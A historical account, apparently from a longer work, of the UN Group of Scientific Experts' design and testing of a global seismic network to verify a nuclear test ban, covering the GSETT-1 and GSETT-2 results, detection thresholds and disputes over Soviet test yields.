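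- the means of sending data promptly between stations and data centres
- the facilities and procedures at each end, with their financial implications
- the cost of establishing the whole system

The experts were also to estimate how well such a system could detect and identify events. Their initial mandate allowed them to use existing data or, where feasible, experiments with all or part of the network.

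The only task the CCD explicitly ruled out was assessing whether the system was adequate for verifying a comprehensive ban. The group was to give governments factual results and leave that assessment to them, and its responsibility was to be "purely scientific". The text does not forbid the experts to negotiate a treaty or judge compliance with one, but it does not list either among their tasks. It also states that nominating an expert did not mean a state accepted that the measures under study were adequate.

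The rule separated the scientific question of what a network could detect from the political question of whether that was enough. Bethe's group had mixed the two in 1958. The United Nations Secretary-General had already given his own answer to the political question in a message to the CCD in February 1976, saying that continued testing was far more dangerous than any tests that might go undetected. Under the 1976 rule, a government could send a seismologist to Geneva without conceding anything, but the group could never tell negotiators that its network was good enough.

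### Members and working method

Any member of the CCD could nominate experts, and other members of the United Nations could do so by invitation. Twelve CCD members and five non-members (Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Norway) took part in the first session, from 2 to 6 August 1976. The Soviet Union did not take part in that session but joined later. By March 1978, experts from 27 countries had taken part.

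Open membership brought in expertise that the CCD lacked. Norway was not a member of the CCD, but it had the large array that the United States had paid for, and Frode Ringdal, who worked there, was the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence. The experts elected Ulf Ericsson of Sweden as chairman. He led the group until he died in November 1982, and in February 1983 they elected Dahlman to succeed him.

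The CCD told the experts to seek consensus in their reports but gave each of them the right to add a dissenting view. They worked informally. Members brought research results from their own countries, small drafting groups turned these into chapters, and Ringdal compiled the chapters into a draft for everyone to review. Officials at home also saw the drafts. Canada's energy and foreign ministries, for example, had about four weeks to review the first full draft of the 1978 report.

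Members did a lot of work between sessions for the third report, published by the Conference on Disarmament (1984), and submitted more than 200 papers over nine sessions. Five study groups dealt with stations, Level I data, the transmission of those data, Level II data and data centres. The members all agreed on the main text and the technical instructions, and they put most of the research summaries into appendices that represented only the views of the countries concerned. This let them include disputed findings without having to agree on them.

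In May 1978 the CCD renewed the group's mandate and asked it to study how to run an experimental test of the network. In August 1979 the CCD's successor renewed the mandate again, asking for detailed instructions and further technical development. The 1979 mandate had no deadline, and the experts held their eighteenth session under it in July 1988.

### From a ground movement to an event bulletin

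Many parts of the design predated the GSE. Ringdal (1987) credits the 1958 conference with the ideas of a worldwide network of sensitive stations, an efficient international exchange of data, and arrays. The GSE's contribution was to work out who would measure what, in what form they would send it, and what the recipient would do with it. The system consisted of more than 50 stations, a telecommunications network and a few International Data Centres (IDCs).

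At each station, an analyst would examine the day's records and reduce every detected signal to a set of numbers, called Level I data. The appendices to the United Nations' *Second Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1979) list 52 items to measure, though only arrays or specially equipped stations could supply some of them. For a P wave, the analyst would record the arrival time to a tenth of a second and whether the ground first moved up or down. The analyst would then measure the largest ground movement and the period of the wave in each of up to four successive intervals, the first three lasting six seconds each. The analyst would also measure the noise in the half-minute before the signal, so that the data centre could work out how clear the signal had been.

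The analyst would also report the largest surface waves with periods of about 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. The centre could use these with the P-wave readings to compare Ms with mb. The instructions stress two secondary arrivals, pP and sP, which travel up from the source and reflect off the surface before reaching the station. The deeper the source, the longer they lag behind the direct P wave, so the delay can reveal an earthquake too deep to be an explosion.

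Part of the list was unfinished in 1979 because there was no agreed way to calculate two measures of the P wave's shape and frequency content. Each station was to describe its own method. Analysts were also to add comments, such as a suspicion that a signal came from a quarry blast. They were to report when a station had been out of operation, since a data centre could otherwise assume that the station had been working and had detected nothing.

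The station's country would then send the numbers over the Global Telecommunication System of the World Meteorological Organization, which national weather services use to exchange observations. This system was cheap and already reached many remote places. In the 1970s a telex link carried about 80 bits a second, enough for a few dozen numbers per signal but far too little for waveforms. The experts also looked at ARPANET, the American research computer network, which already carried seismic data to Norway and Britain. The United States could not commit it to the group's work, and extending it worldwide would have cost far too much.

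At the data centre, analysts and computers would work out which arrivals belonged to the same event, then calculate its position, depth and magnitude. They would add the measurements useful for identification and send the resulting bulletin to every participating country. The experts left it to each state, rather than the centre, to decide whether an event was an explosion.

A government that found an event suspicious could ask for the waveforms, called Level II data. A government-authorised national facility would send the request through an IDC. A station might detect ten or more signals a day, and according to Console the waveforms for one event would be many orders of magnitude larger than the Level I data. The 1979 appendices include tape-recording standards and a list of countries that took part in International Data Post, a postal service.

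Sending only numbers made the system practical with the equipment of the time, but the bulletin then depended on what analysts at the stations noticed. The centre could not recover a weak signal that they overlooked. If enough of them missed the same event, it would not appear in the bulletin, and no government would know to ask for the waveforms.

### What the experts disputed in 1977

Peter Basham, a seismologist who represented Canada, wrote confidential accounts of the meetings for his government. He was guessing when he wrote about Soviet motives, but he recorded arguments that the members kept out of their published reports.

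The experts disagreed about how much to include in Level I. According to Basham's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (1977), the Japanese expert feared that the list would overload many stations, while the Swedes wanted more identification data at an early stage. Basham thought much of the discussion was unproductive because speakers did not separate when to take a measurement from when to use it. He had a practical interest in the outcome because Canada expected to need about two more staff and $60,000 a year even for the modest exchange it favoured.

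The same delegates wanted different kinds of data centre. The British convenor, Thirlaway, suggested a centre that would do little more than locate events and pass on any other data it received. Canada wanted it to screen out obvious earthquakes as well. The Finnish and Norwegian experts gave Basham the impression that they wanted a "super" centre that would analyse all available recordings in detail. He doubted that they had thought through the practicalities. The Americans, the British and the Soviets all wanted each country to continue identifying events for itself, and the Swedes privately accepted this too.

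The group needed details of a network's stations to calculate what the network could do, but in February 1977 it had received none from the Soviet Union. Filson, the American expert, hoped to get some Soviet recordings, so he suggested half-seriously that everyone send sample seismograms to Basham, who would measure the noise on all of them in the same way. Passetchnik, the Soviet expert, replied that this would be far too much work for Basham.

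By the summer the main dispute was over the number of international centres. Basham (1977) reports in *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* that the chapter on data centres went through four drafts in the first week. Several delegations said one centre was technically enough, and the Dutch expert added that any demand for more was political and therefore not the group's business. The Soviets wanted several, including one in the Soviet Union, and pointed out that the weather network had three main hubs, in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. The final wording proposed more than one centre "to achieve a reliability acceptable to all". This allowed the experts to present a political concession as an engineering requirement, although a second centre does offer some insurance against failure or bias at the first.

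They disagreed more about when to test the system. Norway wanted a small team to start at once and produce results by the end of 1978. The Soviet Union proposed an experiment with 45 to 50 stations and three centres, but only after a treaty had entered into force. A test held so late could not have helped governments decide whether to sign. The group put off the details until the CCD had considered its report. Basham could not find out whether the Soviet Union would join an earlier test.

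The calculations of network capability also had a political side. Filson had worked out results for three networks of existing or planned stations. The Soviet delegation asked for a fourth calculation, which assumed that every station performed at least as well as an average Seismological Research Observatory, a type of modern digital station. Basham suspected that the Soviets wanted the report to look as optimistic as possible, to support their view that verification did not need on-site inspection. He did not object to the calculation, provided the report carried suitable warnings. Under their mandate, the experts could not declare a network adequate, but a government could still seek a favourable number to use when arguing about on-site inspection elsewhere.

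The group gave up some useful science to reach consensus. In 1976 the Americans objected to any treatment of yield, so the group put the subject in an appendix. In the 1977 draft the Swedish convenor, Dahlman, removed all the figures and tables, along with a section on how magnitude relates to yield at the American and Soviet test sites. That section dealt with the same difference between test sites that had misled both sides in 1960. Basham believed the Swedes made these cuts to avoid disturbing the test-ban talks that the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom had just begun.

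Basham expected the final report to contain no dissenting views and no striking revelations. He was tempted to say that the most important thing about the work was that two dozen seismologists from East, West and non-aligned countries had agreed on anything at all.

### The reports of 1978 to 1989

The first report went to the CCD on 9 March 1978. In it the group set out the three-part design, estimated what various networks could detect, and recommended an experimental exercise. Estimated coverage was much weaker in the southern hemisphere, partly because the mandate limited the group to existing and planned stations, and most of the good ones were in the north.

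Governments responded within days, as the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting* (1978) shows. The Swedish ambassador, Gustaf Hamilton, welcomed the report but described it as largely theoretical and called for practical tests. His government offered to pay for a permanent data centre in Sweden and to open a temporary one for the tests that year. He also said that the existing stations would strongly deter secret explosions, at least in the northern hemisphere. The experts could not make that judgement about adequacy in their report, but Hamilton could because he represented a government. The American ambassador also endorsed an experimental exercise.

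*Work of the Seismological Expert Group Established by the United Nations* (Husebye and Ringdal, 1978) reprinted a more guarded outside view, an editorial from the journal *Nature*. Its writer thought that seismologists would now most likely detect explosions of 1 or 2 kt in hard rock in most of the northern hemisphere, but might identify them only from 5 to 10 kt. The proposals could not guarantee that anyone would identify a test of about a kiloton. The writer was encouraged that the Soviet Union had let the group use five of its stations in the calculations, but noted that France and China had not taken part.

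In its second report, of July 1979, the group turned the outline into working instructions. The appendices contain the rules for measuring signals, message formats, a study of how to route seismic data through the weather network, and procedures for matching arrivals and calculating magnitudes. They also contain sample bulletins, estimates of data volume and computer specifications. Stations and data centres could now find faults in the design by trying to follow it.

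Part of the third report, of March 1984, described such faults. National trials had shown that extracting Level I data by the existing methods could be a heavy burden, and the group called automatic processing at the data centres one of the most complex problems it faced. Progress towards standard equipment had been slow, and the shortage of good southern stations had barely changed since 1978. The experts considered covering the southern oceans with seismometers on the sea floor and island stations that could detect sound waves travelling through the water.

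The group also corrected its procedure for estimating magnitude. It recommended that data centres account for the noise at stations that had not detected an event, which would counter the bias that had made small Soviet events look too large in American estimates. The report includes a preliminary operations manual for the centres and detailed instructions for a full trial. The weather organisation had approved regular use of its network for seismic data from 1 December 1983, so the group no longer needed special permission for each experiment.

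After a fourth report, on the 1984 data-exchange test, the experts changed the basic design. According to a progress report (Conference on Disarmament, 1988), they reviewed a draft of the fifth report in mid-1988. In that draft, stations would quickly send waveforms along with the numerical measurements, and the IDCs would process both. This moved some of the work from the stations to the centres, where analysts could check a measurement against the recording. The mandate had included methods for rapid waveform exchange since 1979, and by 1984 some members had found that modern links could carry as many waveforms as anyone was likely to request.

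The Conference on Disarmament (1989) published the fifth report on 17 March 1989. The experts treated the "technical concepts" in its subtitle as provisional. According to a later United Nations document, they intended to refine the concepts using the results of their second worldwide test.

### Calculating what a network would detect

The capability estimates in these reports came from a model. The analyst uses the noise at each station and the way seismic waves weaken with distance to estimate how likely the station is to detect an event of a given size in a given place. The analyst then calculates the probability that enough stations would detect the same event to locate it.

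An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that an event counts only if at least three stations detect it, and that each station has a probability p of doing so, independently of the others. With n stations, the chance of success is one minus the chances of zero, one and two detections:

P = 1 − [(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) + ½ n(n − 1) p² (1 − p)^(n−2)]

If p is 0.3 and there are ten stations, the three terms in the brackets are 0.028, 0.121 and 0.233, so the network succeeds about 62% of the time. With twenty stations it succeeds about 96% of the time, even though each station misses the event 70% of the time. This is why the group could hope to build a good network from many ordinary stations.

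The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the other rows of the table show.

| Illustrative case | 10 stations | 20 stations |
|---|---|---|
| Three detections needed, p = 0.3 | 62% | 96% |
| Four detections needed, p = 0.3 | 35% | 89% |
| Three detections needed, p = 0.2 | 32% | 79% |
| Three detections needed, p = 0.5 half the time and 0.1 the other half, for all stations together | 51% | 66% |

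In the last row the average probability at each station is still 0.3, but it rises and falls at the stations together, so doubling their number helps much less. This can happen in practice because a large earthquake sends waves through the whole network and can hide a small event at many stations at once. The experts of 1958 had foreseen that a government might exploit this by setting off a test just after a nearby earthquake.

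Better data can improve the values of p. Ringdal (1977), in *P-wave Detectability Study of Existing World-Wide Seismograph Stations*, argued that the most reliable way to learn what a station can detect is to measure its performance over a long period. He and two colleagues published such estimates for 478 stations. These were much better evidence than a manufacturer's specification or a single noise reading, but because they described stations doing their ordinary work, they did not show how the same stations would perform if they had to make dozens of measurements for every signal and send them by a deadline.

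In 1984 the experts agreed that they could evaluate a global network accurately only by running a full trial. They could write instructions for measuring an amplitude, but they needed a trial to find out whether analysts in 30 countries would measure it the same way, how many messages would arrive garbled or late, and how often a computer would combine signals from two earthquakes into a single false event.

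The design also assumed that governments would send their data every day, including days when they had something to hide. The 1978 *Nature* editorial cast doubt on this by reporting that even seismologists' informal channels for exchanging data were closed on days when the Soviet Union carried out an underground test.

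## The data-exchange tests of 1984 and 1991

The experts tested the telecommunications first. In 1980 and 1981, many of the countries in the group sent shortened Level I data, the numbers that describe each signal, over the World Meteorological Organization's network. They found that the network could carry the data quickly and without distortion, although some technical problems remained. The group first ran the whole process, from seismograph to event bulletin, in its Technical Test of 1984, now known as GSETT-1.

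### Stations, centres and workload in 1984

Stations supplied data for 15 October to 14 December 1984, and the data centres continued issuing bulletins until 15 January 1985. According to a progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1986), the first twelve days were a preparatory phase for establishing reliable communications.

The group wanted to find out whether its instructions for measuring, sending and processing the data worked in practice. It was not trying to measure how small an event the network could detect. In its fourth report to the Conference on Disarmament, *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), the group warned readers not to infer detection thresholds from the test, because the stations were badly distributed for that purpose.

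Twenty-seven countries had signed up for the 1984 test by August of that year, and ten more, including France, Argentina and Pakistan, joined after the group appealed for wider participation. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Campanella and colleagues, 1986) lists 75 stations in 37 countries. Each government chose what to offer, and China offered no stations. The United States nominated six stations as its main contributors. The Soviet Union nominated one, at Obninsk, about 100 km from Moscow and well over 2,000 km from its test site in Kazakhstan.

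Experimental data centres operated in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The Moscow centre's computers were at Obninsk, and Washington's were at the Center for Seismic Studies in Arlington, Virginia, which the US Defense Department funded. The group had planned a fourth centre in Lima but had too little time to prepare it, and the weather circuits to Peru could not carry the traffic.

Under the instructions, every station was to report a minimum set of 13 measurements per signal. Each country was also to try a longer set, which could exceed 50 measurements for a large event, at one or more stations. Analysts at only 15 of the 75 stations attempted the longer set. Most analysts still worked from analogue records. One person could generally finish a station's work in an eight-hour day, but a swarm of earthquakes or a busy quarry could overwhelm anyone working by hand. The station at Scott Base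 in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the test.

*Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts* (North and Basham, 1985) describes the work at three Canadian stations. At Mould Bay in the high Arctic, the operator measured the records himself and sent the numbers by radio telex to Resolute, 500 km away. They then went by satellite to southern Canada, where someone in Ottawa retyped them from a paper copy. The telephone lines to Yellowknife were too poor to carry the data from its seismic array, so the staff posted magnetic tapes. The array worked more than 99% of the time, but the Canadians could use only 90% of its data, largely because they had trouble reading some of the tapes. Most Yellowknife measurements went out three to five days after the recording.

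Two people in Ottawa worked 50 to 60 hours a week throughout the test, and the extra duties at the remote stations added up to about one more full-time job.

### What arrived and what went missing

Thirty-one countries exchanged almost 4,000 messages over the weather network. Most measurements went out within a day. About 74% of the original data messages reached the centres at the first attempt, and 83% after the centres asked for repeats.

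The results behind these averages differed widely by region. Europe's messages arrived 96% of the time and Peru's 40%. The Conference on Disarmament also published the share of each station's data that reached at least one centre over the weather network between 27 October and 14 December. The average was 89% for northern stations and 44% for southern ones. Many stations in Europe and North America lost nothing, but only two and a half of Wellington's 49 days of data reached a centre, and less than one of Bogotá's. The seismic network already had few stations in the south, so each loss there did more harm.

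The causes were mostly administrative. Some countries announced their participation late or used the wrong message headings, and weather offices were slow to update the tables their equipment used to route seismic messages. These updates needed four to six weeks, but the group had allowed only about two for the whole preparatory phase. A few countries could hardly send anything through the network, for reasons nobody identified.

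The weather network had no way to recover a lost message, so the group invented a procedure for requesting repeats. Each centre made its own requests, and national offices often had to send the same message several times. Of the 237 messages that Canada sent, 64 were repeats: 39 for Moscow, 21 for Washington, 3 for Stockholm and one to correct an error. North and Basham could trace a message for only 12 hours after sending it, and they always learned of a loss much later than that. Repeats also tended to come too late to be useful. In Stockholm, 58% of the messages recovered this way arrived after events had been calculated.

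About 30% of the messages the centres received were duplicates, and one message arrived 24 times. Nearly half had some irregularity in form, and staff spent hours correcting these messages so that a computer could read them.

The group judged the test "very successful" overall. That is a fair judgment of the procedures, since 37 countries had followed one set of instructions and better preparation could fix most of the faults. Peter McGregor, the Australian coordinator, had already fixed some of them during the test by asking for weekly reports, which were not in the plan. The results were less encouraging about how a treaty network would perform. About a quarter of the data from participating stations did not reach any centre through the weather network, even though every government involved was trying to help.

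### Three centres and three bulletins

During the 49 days of the main phase, the centres together located 953 different events, about 19 a day, but no single centre found all of them.

| Centre | Events located | Also located by Moscow | Also located by Stockholm | Also located by Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 415 | – | 87% | 87% |
| Stockholm | 761 | 47% | – | 80% |
| Washington | 757 | 48% | 80% | – |

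The centres were supposed to work from the same data, but they never did. Different messages went missing on the way to each centre, and staff at different centres made different decisions about whether to accept stations whose countries had joined at the last minute. The centres had no direct link through which to correct these differences.

They also used different criteria for what counted as an event. In Moscow an analyst grouped the P-wave arrivals by hand and gave them to a computer program that was reliable only with more than eight to ten stations. Stockholm and Washington used a program that Swedish seismologists had written to follow the group's rules, which favoured finding as many new events as possible. It proposed two or three false events a day, which analysts then removed. About 40% of the events in Stockholm's bulletins rested on five stations or fewer, compared with about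 24% in Moscow's. The longer lists were not necessarily better, because the group did not settle how many of the events located from so few stations were real.

The bulletins differed because of the input data and the settings people chose; the computers themselves had little effect. The Center for Seismic Studies' *Technical Report for the Period 1 January* (1986) describes how staff at the American centre ran the Stockholm version of the program on their own machine, using a sample of 11 days of data. They obtained the same 45 events, and the only differences were a tenth of a second in the time of one event and a kilometre in the depth of another.

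One of these settings could have been serious for a test ban, because it could remove the kind of event the network was supposed to find. When the program calculated a location, it discarded any reading that deviated by more than 1.5 times the expected error. If an event had only a few readings, losing one could remove the event from the list. The Washington staff noticed that the program would have rejected a small presumed explosion of 18 October 1984 in eastern Kazakhstan, the region of the main Soviet test site.

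The same staff checked the automatic detector that picked out possible signals at three of the American stations. It flagged 6,500 possible signals, and analysts discarded just over half. The staff compared the discarded signals with a US earthquake list and found only 12 that the analysts should clearly have kept. Careless reading at these stations was therefore not a major cause of missed events, but most stations in the test had neither the equipment nor the staff to work this way.

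The centres were supposed to compare their results and agree on a bulletin before sending it out, but they were too busy to try until the last two weeks. Stockholm and Washington then confirmed 92 to 93% of Moscow's events and 84 to 87% of each other's. Some of the improvement probably came from better communications. The centres still ran out of time to produce a single agreed bulletin.

### The Soviet proposal to exchange waveforms

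While reviewing these results in March 1986, the group's members disagreed about the direction of their work. Some delegations thought the work should reflect the state of the test-ban discussions and regarded it as "organically linked" with progress towards a treaty. Others replied that this was outside the group's scientific responsibilities.

In August 1986 the Soviet delegation proposed that the group develop a system for exchanging recorded waveforms, known as Level II data. The existing design supplied these only on request. With the new system, analysts at a data centre would no longer depend entirely on the stations' measurements.

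This was a considerable change for the Soviet Union, whose expert had declined to supply sample recordings in 1977. Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in March 1985 and had stopped Soviet nuclear testing that August. He was trying to persuade the United States to do the same, while American officials argued that they could not verify a ban. Offering waveforms helped his case. It also fitted the long-standing Soviet argument that good seismic data would reduce the need for inspections on Soviet territory.

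Waveform exchange had also become practical. In 1984, 15 stations in six countries already used computers to detect signals and help measure them from digital records. Telecommunications had been the harder problem. The slower weather circuits ran at 75 baud, or about ten characters a second, and traffic from the 1984 test would have occupied one of them for about two hours a day. In the 1991 test, national centres sent about 500 megabytes in six weeks, which would have taken 19 months at that speed. By 1991 many countries could use public data networks, direct telephone connections between computers, or satellites.

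In 1987 the group agreed to test the exchange of waveforms and measurements together on a worldwide scale.

### GSETT-2

The group prepared much more thoroughly for the 1991 test than for the 1984 one. It set up the equipment, ran limited trials and revised the instructions after each one. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) reported in February that 24 countries had taken part in a rehearsal from 26 November to 2 December 1990. Finland was helping Zambia to participate, and Austria was helping Peru. The experts regretted that so few countries from South America and Africa had joined, but decided not to delay the main test.

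That test ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991. The data covered the first 42 days, to 2 June, and the last week was for finishing the bulletins. According to preliminary results that the Conference on Disarmament (1991) published in August, 34 countries provided data from 60 stations, including 12 arrays. There were now four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, near Washington. High-speed links connected them, although the Moscow–Washington link was not ready until a week after the test began.

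More than 100 people at the national centres sent in about 65,000 signal detections and more than 80,000 waveform segments. Fewer than 2% of the messages had format errors. The 1984 figure of nearly half covered every kind of irregularity, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the centres had clearly solved most of that problem. Lateness was harder to fix. About 20% of the detections missed the deadline, and the final bulletins usually came out a day or two behind the seven-day schedule, though a few were at least 15 days late.

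Staff at the data centres requested extra waveforms and found several hundred signals in them that the national centres had not reported. The waveforms also helped staff estimate the depths of events better. However, a data centre had to suspect an event before it knew which waveforms to request.

The bulletins still disagreed. Only about 40% of the events in the final list appeared in all four centres' bulletins, and 60% appeared in at least three. Poor communications could explain much of the disagreement in 1984, but by 1991 the centres had fast links and exchanged draft lists every day. The group promised to study further why the results were not essentially identical.

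More than half of the reported signals could not be matched to any event, about the same as in 1984. One reason was that the stations were still badly distributed. About half of them were in or near Europe, where they recorded many quarry blasts and small mine collapses. In Africa and South America, an event recorded by one station could easily be too far from the others for anyone to confirm it.

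### How small an event did the network detect?

Three seismologists at NORSAR, the Norwegian institute, independently estimated the network's performance by comparing the final GSETT-2 bulletins with the monthly bulletins of the US National Earthquake Information Center (NORSAR *Semiannual Technical Summary*, 1992). The American bulletins gave body-wave magnitudes for 829 events during the test. The seismologists counted an event as detected if GSETT-2 had placed it within 3 degrees (about 330 km) and 60 seconds of the location and time given in the American bulletins.

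They then fitted a curve to the results. It assumes that the probability of detection rises with magnitude m according to a cumulative normal distribution:

P(m) = Φ((m − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the standard cumulative normal function, μ is the magnitude at which the network detects half of all events, and σ describes how gradually detection improves. The 90% threshold is μ + 1.29σ.

The last column of the table converts the results into yields with the hard-rock formula for Semipalatinsk.

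| Area | 50% threshold (mb) | 90% threshold (mb) | Yield at the 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 kt |
| Northern hemisphere | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.9 kt |
| Southern hemisphere | 4.1 | 5.1 | 7.4 kt |

The summary of the same study gives 5.0 for the southern 90% threshold, which would correspond to 5.4 kt.

The global figure of about 2 kt depends on several assumptions:

- The explosion is tamped in hard rock and in old, stable crust. In Nevada, magnitude 4.7 would correspond to nearly 9 kt.
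- The American magnitudes are on the same scale as those in the formula. The NORSAR team did not test them for bias.
- An explosion is as easy to detect as an earthquake of the same magnitude.
- The location of the explosion is typical of the places where the 829 events occurred.

The fitted curve also adds some uncertainty. The team capped σ at 0.80 to limit the influence of outliers, and the published thresholds imply a value close to that cap. Without the cap, the 90% threshold might have been higher.

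The matching rule was also generous. A bulletin entry 300 km from the true position would be useless for sending inspectors, because the later treaty limits an inspection to an area equal to that of a circle with a radius of about 18 km. The NORSAR paper notes that the network appears to detect better when the location requirement is looser.

Dense coverage greatly lowered the detection threshold. In NORSAR's *Regional detection performance during GSETT-2* (1991), Ringdal compared the bulletins with a Finnish list of events in Finland, north-west Russia and nearby areas. The 90% threshold there was near magnitude 2.5, mainly because of three sensitive arrays. That figure is on a regional magnitude scale that nobody had properly matched to mb, so it cannot safely be converted to a yield or subtracted from the global threshold. Ringdal called the result in a sense the "best" regional performance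 of the test and said it did not represent the rest of the world.

### From four centres to one

Some of the missed earthquakes showed how having several equal centres could make the bulletin worse. NORSAR listed 16 northern events of magnitude 4.5 or more that did not match an entry in the final bulletin:

- No centre had reported six of them.
- Three were aftershocks of a Caucasus earthquake on 29 April, which the centres had at first been too busy to process.
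- The other seven were in the bulletin but too far from the American position.

For three of those seven, the procedure for combining the bulletins discarded one centre's position, which was much better than the one that went into the final bulletin. The largest of the three was a magnitude 5.0 earthquake in south-western China on 26 May. The closest entry in the final bulletin placed it about 1,300 km away, in Thailand, with a magnitude of 3.7. Two of the seven large southern events that failed to match had the same problem.

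Having multiple centres had also caused other problems. In 1984 the centres added to the work of national offices by sending separate requests for the same messages. In 1991 they received more than 3,000 duplicate messages, totalling several hundred megabytes. They also had to exchange and reconcile draft lists every day, while falling behind schedule on the final bulletin. Reconciling the lists took skilled analysts away from examining waveforms.

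The group dropped the plan for several equal centres when it redesigned the system after GSETT-2. In GSETT-3, its third worldwide test, countries sent their data to one International Data Centre. The technical case for a single centre was strong, and the politics had also changed, because the Soviet Union, which had insisted on several centres, ceased to exist in December 1991.

Four official bulletins had been poor protection against error or bias at any one centre, since a government with four different answers would not know which to believe. Access to the waveforms protected better because any country with competent seismologists could repeat the analysis of an event that mattered to it.

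### What earthquakes could not test

Earthquakes provided plenty of events for practice, but they are not spread evenly over the Earth, so a threshold estimated from them mostly describes the places where they are common. The NORSAR team noted that its estimates were only as representative as the reference events. A government could test in a region with few earthquakes, where the 1991 bulletins gave little evidence of what the network would detect.

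Earthquakes also radiate P waves less evenly than explosions do, so the same stations might detect explosions and earthquakes of equal average magnitude at different rates. Staff at the Center for Seismic Studies found that the radiation pattern might affect estimates of a station's detection threshold.

Neither test did much to advance identification. In 1984 the estimated error in depth was larger than the depth itself for 75% of events, so the centres could seldom use depth to rule out an explosion. The Stockholm centre obtained both surface-wave and body-wave magnitudes for no more than 20% of events above mb 4.5, even though comparing the two was the best-established method of identification. In 1991, after 15 years of meetings, the group acknowledged that it had not yet addressed identification, which it called "of crucial importance" to governments monitoring a ban.

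The tests also depended on cooperation. Participants knew the dates in advance, and each government decided which stations to include. In 1984, a country trying to hide an explosion could have withheld its data for a day without attracting attention, because so many messages were going missing by accident. Analysts also left out many small local events that they took for quarry blasts, because they saw no use in reporting them. Some said they could not always tell such blasts from local earthquakes. Signals from a small nuclear test near a working mine might therefore never have been reported to a data centre.

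The Caucasus earthquake suggests what might happen if a government fired a test during a series of aftershocks. The centres had no time to process three of the aftershocks, which had magnitudes of 4.5 to 4.7. Explosions of 1.2 to 2.2 kt would have the same magnitudes by the Semipalatinsk formula. The centres found the aftershocks when they reprocessed the data, so the recordings would still have been available to a suspicious government. The NORSAR team separately compared GSETT-2 and the American bulletin with a local Russian list, and found that GSETT-2 had detected aftershocks about 0.3 magnitude units smaller than those in the American bulletin. The advantage was greatest in the first few hours, when the signals overlapped most.

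Decoupling was a harder problem. A fully decoupled 1 kt explosion might have a magnitude of about 2.6. If the global curve from 1991 holds at that size, which is a rough extrapolation, a worldwide network of this quality would detect such an explosion only about 8% of the time.

Seismologists could detect much smaller events by concentrating on a known test site. In February 1992 the NORSAR team continuously calculated the largest event at Novaya Zemlya that could have escaped three arrays in Norway and Finland. They concluded that nothing of magnitude 2.6 or more had occurred there all month. The limit rose above 2.6 for a total of 43 minutes, and they could attribute each rise to a large event elsewhere or a short failure at the most important array. A government could not count on this method missing a test, because the analysts also knew when the arrays were less able to detect events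 at the site. But they needed measurements of actual explosions to convert the magnitude limit into a limit on yield.

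## Measurements made at nuclear test sites

Because an earthquake has no yield in kilotons, seismologists could calibrate the magnitude scale only with explosions measured at close range. In the 1980s they obtained such measurements largely outside the GSE, first through a private agreement between an American environmental organisation and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, then through an official experiment by the two governments. Both took place during a dispute over whether the Soviet Union was breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974.

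### The dispute over the 150 kt limit

Seismology had little influence on the limit itself. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kt, and President Nixon proposed 100 kt when he arrived in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Secretary of State Kissinger raised the offer to 150 kt because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits.

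Both governments said they were observing the treaty, although neither had ratified it. But in March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation". This claim depended on estimating the tests' yields from seismic magnitudes recorded outside the Soviet Union.

American analysts had derived their conversion formula from explosions in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Both places lie above hot upper mantle that absorbs much of the P wave, so the formula overstated yields at Semipalatinsk, where the mantle is colder. The Americans had evidence of this problem from their own 1965 Longshot test on an Alaskan island, an 80 kt explosion for which the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kt.

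If the magnitude-yield relation has a slope of 0.75, the Longshot error is 0.43 magnitude units. One estimate of the difference between Nevada and eastern Kazakhstan is about 0.35 units. Without any correction, a legal Soviet test of 150 kt would seem to be about 440 kt. If analysts corrected for only 0.2 of the 0.35, they would still get nearly 240 kt.

The argument was therefore about the size of the correction. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) attributed the accusations of cheating to a failure to correct properly for differences between the sites. Outsiders could not check the official calculation directly because the constants in the American formula were classified.

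Random error could also make a test below the 150 kt limit appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 Soviet tests, out of more than 200 since 1974, whose best yield estimates could exceed 150 kt, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. The estimates were usually uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that the true yield should lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 100 kt test would appear to exceed 150 kt about 13% of the time. A government that tested close to the limit and obeyed it would therefore still be expected to produce a few estimates above 150 kt.

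This scatter would have done little to help a country cheat. Under the same assumptions, a 200 kt test has about a 21% chance of measuring below 150 kt, but the chance that five such tests would all do so is about 1 in 2,500. An error in the correction for geology is more serious because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, so more measurements of the same kind do not remove it.

To help each government estimate the other's yields, the treaty's original protocol required them to exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Several senators would not consent to ratification because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields, so the data that might have reduced their doubt did not arrive until June 1988. The protocol also gave neither government a way to check the yields that the other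 declared.

Seismologists had meanwhile found a way to reduce the error without going to the test site. In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli proposed estimating Soviet yields from the Lg wave, which travels through the Earth's crust and so largely avoids the difference in the mantle. Ringdal and Bernt Hokland of NORSAR applied the idea to digital recordings from NORSAR's large array, about 4,000 km from the test site. Ringdal and colleagues recount that explosions in the southern part of the site had larger P waves, relative to their Lg waves, than those in the north. The tests that had aroused most suspicion were in the south. A single correction for the whole site would therefore have left some yield estimates too high.

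### The scientists' agreement of 1986

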